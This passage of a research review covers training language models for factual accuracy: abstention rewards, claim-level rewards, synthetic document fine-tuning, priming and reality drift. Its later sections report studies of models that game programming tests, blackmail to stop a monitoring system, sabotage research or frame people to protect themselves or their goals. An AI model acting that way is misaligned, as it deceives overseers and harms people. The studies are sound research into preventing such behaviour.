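Fine-tuning on correct answers made the model less accurate and stopped it from declining to answer, which is further evidence against the idea that true training text produces a truthful model. The three-way reward removed more than half of the errors and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy fell further in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent. With this reward, the model learned when to use the facts it already had but did not learn new ones.

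*TIAR* (2026) points out that the three-way reward fixes the threshold for answering at 50 per cent, because a model that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average when it answers. It proposes varying the reward for declining with the difficulty of the question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for declining greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

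### Rewarding longer answers for checked claims

A long answer can be partly right, so a reward has to assess its claims separately. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore, an automatic tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. Training in reasoning had not solved the problem by itself, since two models with that training, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, made unsupported claims at rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models without it.

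The team first tried preference pairs. For each question they generated ten answers and picked two, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋, that differed as much as possible in their share of supported claims. Direct preference optimisation then minimises

−log σ( β log [p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − β log [p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)] )

where p₀ is the model before training and β sets how far the new model may move away from it. This makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The two answers had to be within about 10 per cent of each other in length, because the more accurate answer is usually shorter and the model would otherwise just learn to be brief.

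Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. An answer with a single correct claim is 100 per cent accurate, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 is only 90 per cent accurate, though it is usually far more useful. Rewarding the number of correct claims as well leads to a different trick. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many true facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore has three parts:

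F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if another language model rates the answer above the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the importance of detail and relevance.

On six sets of questions, this reduced the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points. The answers contained 23 per cent more supported claims, and a language model that compared them with the originals judged them no less helpful. The gain is large, and unlike most of the training for short answers, this training did not make the model say less. But a slower version of VeriScore, which supplied the reward, also measured the result, so some of the gain may reflect what VeriScore counts as supported.

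Other rewards involve different trade-offs. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), the method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) checks an answer against retrieved documents, then gives an all-or-nothing reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores both how many of the relevant true facts an answer includes and how many of its claims are true. It bases these scores on verified facts that the original model could already state, so training does not push the model to make claims beyond its knowledge.

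### Holding back on poorly supported claims

Ordinary fine-tuning can also avoid teaching a model to be confident about doubtful claims. In *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), each sentence of a training answer has a risk score between 0 and 1, which is higher if the sentence has less support. A sentence that relies on an earlier one takes on the earlier one's risk if that is higher. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss for each token that states part of a fact:

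penalty = −r log(1 − p)

Here r is the risk and p is the probability the model gives the token in the training text. For a risk of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.80 when p is 0.8 and 0.46 when p is 0.6, so it pushes the model to be less certain. A mask restricts the penalty to factual tokens. The method also skips any token that is not the model's first choice, or that would no longer be if its probability were cut in proportion to the risk.

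Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests by 0.5 to 2.8 points in three models. Average scores on general tests also rose, though in one Qwen model the rise came mostly from better instruction-following, and in a Llama model the MMLU score fell from 50.7 to 47.7. Stronger penalties reduced general ability. The gains on the factual tests are weak evidence about facts stored in the weights, because two of the tests supplied relevant passages with each question and the third measured whether an answer agreed with a text.

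### Learning which sources to trust

All of these methods need someone to check the model's claims or test what it knows. It would be more useful if a model learned from its training text which sources are reliable and gave more weight to claims from those sources.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a weak form of this. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and questions asked about the alias, such as what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions and the other only for definitions that did not.

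The second stage trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could show which definitions were right. The model still learned more from definitions with the first, reliable tag, and later answered questions about those aliases more accurately. The first stage had therefore changed how the model learned. One possible reason is that training on a definition and training on its questions change the weights in more similar directions when the definition has the reliable tag.

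The effect was small but consistent, appeared in several kinds of model and grew with model size. It depended on details such as word order in the definitions. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, a tag that the model had never seen worked better than the trusted one. They could not explain this result.

The model also learned the trusted source's errors. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, it absorbed false definitions from the trusted source more than true ones from the distrusted source. A developer who marked verified facts with a reliable tag would have to expect the model to absorb any mistakes that got through checking in the same way.

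Nobody has shown this effect with the kind of text that real models learn from, and the results from synthetic documents are discouraging. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing claims to respected institutions did not affect models' belief in them, and that most disclaimers had little effect. The tags probably worked better because they predicted the answers to thousands of training questions, whereas a respected name in a document predicts much less.

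A related idea is that models learn a truthful persona. People who are careful about one subject are often careful about others, so a model that predicts their writing could learn to represent the kind of author who gets things right. Fine-tuning on true answers might then strengthen that persona and improve answers on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

This idea would explain why, in the 2024 study, training on known facts improved answers to unrelated kinds of question. It also fits the harm from unknown facts, since a model has no way to distinguish an unfamiliar truth from an invention, and so no basis for associating it with a careful author. But both results have simpler explanations. Training on known facts may make stored facts easier to retrieve, and training on unknown facts may make similar facts interfere with each other. Krestnikov's small models also failed to favour the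 truth when the errors followed a consistent rule, so coherent false texts could presumably form a persona just as well. The idea remains plausible, and it would be a reason to include many facts that the model already treats as true.

### How often current models guess

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These percentages are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

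| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but also made fewer errors. The safeguard cut errors in every model, by two-thirds or more in three of them. It also lowered accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would leave it out.

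When the question stated the scoring rule, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With a 3-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

In at least one later model, knowledge has continued to improve faster than the tendency to decline questions the model can't answer correctly. Live in the Future, an online publication, reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, the highest score of any model by then. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten rather than declining to answer.

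## What else changes when facts are written in

Training a fact into a model also affects the model's answers to other questions. The fact may have too little effect on tasks where it is relevant, or it may affect answers where it doesn't belong, so that "350°F" starts to appear in answers about saunas. The training can also damage general abilities, as happened with long sequences of direct edits and in O'Neill and colleagues' 20-fact experiment. Learning unfamiliar facts can cause errors about familiar ones.

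### Surprising words spread furthest

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how far single texts spread into unrelated answers. They built a collection of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish, with 110 texts containing each of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" or "ramen". The texts range from plain true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to words in random order.

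The team trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. One text linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion. The researchers call this effect priming and measure it as

S = average over test prompts t of [ P_after(keyword | t) / P_before(keyword | t) ]

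The test prompts share the keyword's theme but are otherwise unrelated to the text, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If training raises the probability of "vermilion" after this prompt from 0.0001 to 0.01, the prompt contributes a ratio of 100. The same ratio, calculated for the text's own wording, measures how well the model memorised the text.

The team measured eight properties before training, and the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text. When this probability was below about 0.001 there was usually priming, and above that there was very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts, so the keyword's starting probabilities on those prompts are the same for every text. The pattern within a keyword therefore can't be due to rare words having more room to rise. The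 pattern appeared after the model had seen a text only three times, once every 20 batches. The effect was much weaker when the prompts were about another theme, such as jobs instead of colours.

Surprise predicts priming whether or not the text is true. A model already gives "350" a high probability in a sentence about baking cakes, so training on that sentence should do little harm elsewhere. A verified fact that corrects a popular error could spread much as an outlandish falsehood does, because the model gives the right answer a low probability. But the priming score can exaggerate the practical harm, since a word that becomes a hundred times as probable may still be very rare.

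Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. A surprising text requires a larger change in probability, so priming might accompany memorisation. Priming and memorisation rose together in PaLM 2 during the first five training steps, but not in Gemma or Llama.

### Diluting the surprise and dropping the largest updates

The team's first remedy is to have a language model rewrite any passage whose keyword is very improbable, adding intermediate descriptions that lead up to the keyword. Instead of jumping from joy to vermilion, the new text might first mention a warm colour, then a bright orange-red, and then vermilion. This "stepping-stone" method spreads the surprise over several words. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, it reduced the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. Ordinary rewording and adding the text's logical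 consequences both helped less.

The second remedy is to discard the largest 8 per cent of the weight updates during training. The researchers had earlier tried keeping only the largest 15 per cent, which preserved both the memorised text and the priming. Discarding the largest updates reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 per cent, while the model still memorised the text and predicted Wikipedia passages as well as before. The method also reduced priming in Gemma and Llama.

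Both results are promising for verified facts, but the memorisation score covers only the original wording. The researchers did not test whether a model could still apply the fact in a new task. To do so, the model must let the fact influence answers beyond that wording, and a remedy that keeps the fact out of irrelevant answers might also keep it out of relevant ones.

### Beliefs next to an implanted falsehood

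If a model comes to believe a fact, its beliefs about the fact's consequences should change too. One small experiment used truth probes to score related statements before and after synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The three implanted falsehoods were the cake story, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and arithmetic whose results depend on location.

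In the smaller model, training on the cake story raised the probe's average probability for the story itself by 0.53 and for its consequences by 0.27. In the larger model, the story's probability rose by 0.38, but that of its consequences fell by 0.02. Only the strange arithmetic clearly spread to related statements in the larger model. However, training also changed the smaller model's scores for unrelated statements that should have stayed the same, while the larger model's scores for them mostly did not change. Each group had only 20 statements, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that avoiding unwanted spread can also reduce useful spread.

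The falsehoods also made ordinary true and false statements harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, while neutral dialogues left it unchanged. Training on mathematical reasoning also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so some of the effect may come from the change of subject rather than the falsehoods. If so, verified facts about a specialised subject could have a similar effect.

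### When the taught belief does not guide conduct

A model can pass detailed tests of belief and still not behave as the belief would suggest. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this with reward hacking. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests sometimes go on to deceive users or help with harmful requests, which is known as emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, developers say in the training prompts that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but this largely prevents the cheating from spreading to other behaviour.

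Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens), mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates, and it judged its own examples of cheating more favourably.

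Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, which a model could pass only by cheating. They scored misconduct from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Without the documents, five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents made the misconduct worse. Inoculation prompts kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

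The documents had also increased misconduct on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, but the main result held even without that test. The two researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. This is plausible because a document defending reward hacking usually has to mention why people worry about it.

A second experiment used about 19,000 documents to teach a new association between reward hacking and a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model justified actions by their consequences much more often than before. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had a comparable effect alone. SDF can therefore influence what a model learns later, but at this scale it did not override an association from pretraining. The experiments used only one model and one set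 of programming problems, so the limit could be different for other models or tasks.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) reports a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations changed their answers to political questions and also behaved differently in a task that measured gender bias. Models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed their attitude only on closely related questions, and their behaviour in practical tasks stayed the same.

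The two interventions covered different subjects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text's format. A fact also doesn't always determine what a model should do. Someone can accept that doctors diagnose too much without knowing what to recommend to a particular patient. But the right oven temperature is a number that can be put directly into a program, which may be why implanted facts of that kind affected practical tasks in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

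### Principles, stories and advice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the effects of training on documents did carry over to situations very different from those in the documents. They tested models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to protect itself or its goal. Training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The documents did not target these scenarios, and many of the stories were only about difficult conversations.

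Conversations worked even better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice in line with the constitution. The team compared this with training on dilemmas much like those in the tests:

| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15 |
| Refusing and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 | 3 |
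| The same with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Most of the reduction in misconduct came from a final editing step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also behaved best in a broader automated assessment, so it is less likely to have merely learned to pass these scenarios.

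Models still recalled the constitution's contents more accurately after training on documents than after training on questions and answers made from the same material. The researchers suggest this is because models already learn facts from documents in pretraining, whereas training them to answer questions about unfamiliar material may teach them that an assistant makes things up.

### Why the results disagree

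Quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Jose and Stastny used 200 million tokens, while Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct with only 14 million tokens of stories. Their experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Jose and Stastny | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that read the documents | Finished assistant | Base model |
| Lesson of the documents | A usually bad behaviour is acceptable | How a good AI acts, and why |
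| Later reinforcement learning | Rewarded cheating | Rewarded harmless behaviour |

The last difference seems the most important. In the Anthropic experiment, the later training favoured much the same behaviour as the documents, and the improvement persisted and grew. In the other experiment, the later training rewarded the behaviour that was supposed to stay contained. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

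Nutter and colleagues provide further evidence that later training matters. They tested models with 120 billion weights that another team had trained on constitutional documents before turning them into assistants. Before the later stages of training, these models never chose blackmail, while models trained without the documents chose it 19 per cent of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 31.5 per cent with the documents and 37 per cent without, and after reinforcement learning they were 32.5 and 45 per cent. Most of the initial benefit had disappeared, though nothing suggests that the later training was designed to reward blackmail.

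The content of the lesson probably matters too. An account of a good character and the reasons for its choices gives a model something to apply in new situations, but a claim that reward hacking helps developers has little bearing on blackmail. The distinction between new and existing associations explains less here, because Kutasov and colleagues think their stories worked partly by countering an existing association, formed by the many untrustworthy AI systems in science fiction. Nobody has yet tested these differences separately.

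This is another reason to write training texts that both state a verified fact and use it. For example, a document about excessive diagnosis could explain when a further test is unnecessary, and a conversation could apply this to a patient.

### Traces on unrelated text

Even when SDF succeeds, it can leave a constant bias that has nothing to do with the current prompt. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions they calculated

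d = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

where h is the residual stream in the middle layer. Translating d into words gave terms such as "culinary" for a model trained on the cake story, although the web passages were not about cooking. When the researchers added a multiple of d to the activations while the model wrote, it produced text like its training documents.

These traces were strong enough to reveal the subject of the training. GPT-5 identified at least the general subject for 91 per cent of the models when it was given information from the activation differences and allowed up to five questions, but for only 39 per cent when it had 50 questions and no activation differences.

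The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring text about cakes. The researchers tested this by replacing only the part of the activations along d with its value from the original model. This worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models. In Qwen and Llama, it improved predictions of ordinary web text, as expected if the bias had been harming them. The result for Gemma was unclear because almost any such replacement disturbed that model.

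Mixing in ordinary text greatly reduced the traces. Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 synthetic documents helped a good deal, and adding 80,000 brought the models' writing close to normal. However, the mixture also weakened belief in the implanted facts in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The loss was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. A corpus of verified facts on many subjects should leave a weaker trace than one about cakes alone, because its documents have less in common.

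Researchers sometimes leave out the ordinary text on purpose so that the model readily brings up an implanted fact during a task. They also write documents about that kind of task, such as correcting oven software, rather than about baking in general. This helps when a fact spreads too little, but it can worsen the opposite problem, where a fact spreads too much.

### General ability after 542 facts

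Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, measured how training a model on invented facts affects its general ability. The facts describe plausible elections, disasters and sporting events from 2030 to 2035. They contradict little of what a model knows, so they are more like obscure truths than like a false law of gravity. Their method, SYNAPSE, first trains a model on synthetic news articles about the events. It then uses preference pairs to teach the model to favour correct, reasoned answers and to decline when the facts do not supply an answer.

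After 542 facts were written into an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, it answered 73.7 per cent of questions about the events correctly, compared with an average of 63.3 per cent for methods that put the facts in the prompt. It was better than those methods at explaining consequences but worse at exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Giving it ten retrieved facts corrected this weakness. Verified facts often depend on an exact number, so a model may need to look the number up even when it understands the subject.

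The table shows the training's effect on other abilities, in per cent. For the last column, half of the preference data came from TULU-3, a general collection.

| Test | Original | Event data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 33.0 | 26.8 | 31.1 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.5 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 74.2 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 22.8 | 14.0 | 24.8 |
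| Declining unanswerable questions | 81.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |

General data recovered most of the losses in Llama but less in an OLMo model, whose MMLU-Pro score fell from 40.9 per cent to 35.5 per cent without general data and to 37.4 per cent with it. The largest remaining losses were in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, which the event data hardly covered.

General data does not show a model which related facts a new fact leaves unchanged, so Zheng and colleagues tried more specific examples in another test. They trained the Llama model on 100 false changes to real facts, then asked related questions whose answers should have stayed the same. Accuracy on these fell from 54 to 10 per cent. When the training also included machine-written questions with unchanged answers, accuracy was 52 per cent, and the model learned the changes slightly better. This precaution would also suit verified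 corrections. For example, someone teaching a model the location of a company's new headquarters could include questions about the company's founder and about other companies in the old city.

### Telling real things from invented ones

SDF can also make a model more likely to treat invented things as real, which Nutter and colleagues call reality drift. They ask whether a person, product or company is "real or fictional" and measure the probability that the model continues with "real". Training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on documents about AI systems with unusual habits raised this probability from 3 per cent to an average of 53 per cent for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1 to 55 per cent for Harry Potter.

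Synthetic documents often mention invented people and companies as if they existed, and the drift may come partly from the model learning to accept such names. Using only real names in documents about verified facts might help, but nobody has tested this.

Probes also showed a narrower gap between real and made-up things, but mostly because real things now scored as less real. The drift therefore affects more than the wording of one answer, though its direction differed between the two methods.

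A common precaution is to begin every synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model reads but does not learn to write. The model can then associate the documents' contents with the tag instead of with ordinary conversation. In the Qwen model, the tag reduced the average probability that made-up things were real from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, and that well-known fictional things were real from 51.7 to 25.7 per cent. The tag also weakened the habits the documents were meant to teach, so some researchers leave it out when they need a model to act on the material.

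Training on many facts together may also offer protection. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained on more than a thousand facts kept most of the distinction that SDF on a single fact weakens, which is encouraging for a large collection of verified facts. But they tied each fact to a tag in the prompt, and they included true facts and ordinary instructions in the training data. Any of these could have helped, so the result does not show that the number of facts made the difference.

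### Adding an update from an earlier checkpoint

Nutter and colleagues attribute much of the damage to training the finished assistant on documents. Grafting avoids this by calculating the weight change on the base model and then adding it to the assistant. For the five false claims they implanted in the Qwen model, they also tested the model at an earlier point in ordinary SDF, when belief was about as strong as after grafting.

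| Model | Belief in the claims | General ability | Real minus made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary SDF | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The third measure is the average probability that real things are real minus the average probability that made-up things are real. Decisiveness measures how consistently a model prefers one thing to another across 500 items. It is the average of |2p − 1|, multiplied by 100, where p is the fitted probability of choosing the first item in a pair. It ranges from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfectly consistent ones.

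When grafting and ordinary SDF produced similar levels of belief, grafting preserved nearly all of the general ability and most of the other two measures. Stopping ordinary SDF early hardly helped, so grafting's advantage does not come merely from implanting the claims less strongly. In a single run on the 284-billion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with documents about animal welfare, grafting avoided only 37 per cent of the reality drift. Grafting can also weaken what the documents teach. In the 70-billion-weight Llama model, habits taught by grafting scored 42.5 out of 100 for strength, compared with 74.6 after ordinary SDF.

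To test the full process, the researchers trained a Qwen base model on the animal-welfare documents and then turned it into an assistant with 200,000 examples. This model showed almost no reality drift. Training on the documents after the assistant stage reduced the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 82 to 3 per cent, while grafting left it at 65. If a developer can repeat the later training, adding the documents before it appears to do the least damage, though the model must then retain the facts through that training.

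The choice of earlier checkpoint also matters. In OLMo 3 models with 32 billion weights, only weight changes calculated before instruction training avoided most of the damage. But *Graft organisms*, a collection of LoRA corrections trained at different stages, shows that a correction trained too early can fail. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, a correction from the end of the first pretraining stage had almost no effect on the finished assistant. In a 32-billion-weight model, a correction from the later mid-training stage worked as well as training the assistant directly and preserved its abilities better. These were single runs, but together the results favour the last checkpoint before instruction training.
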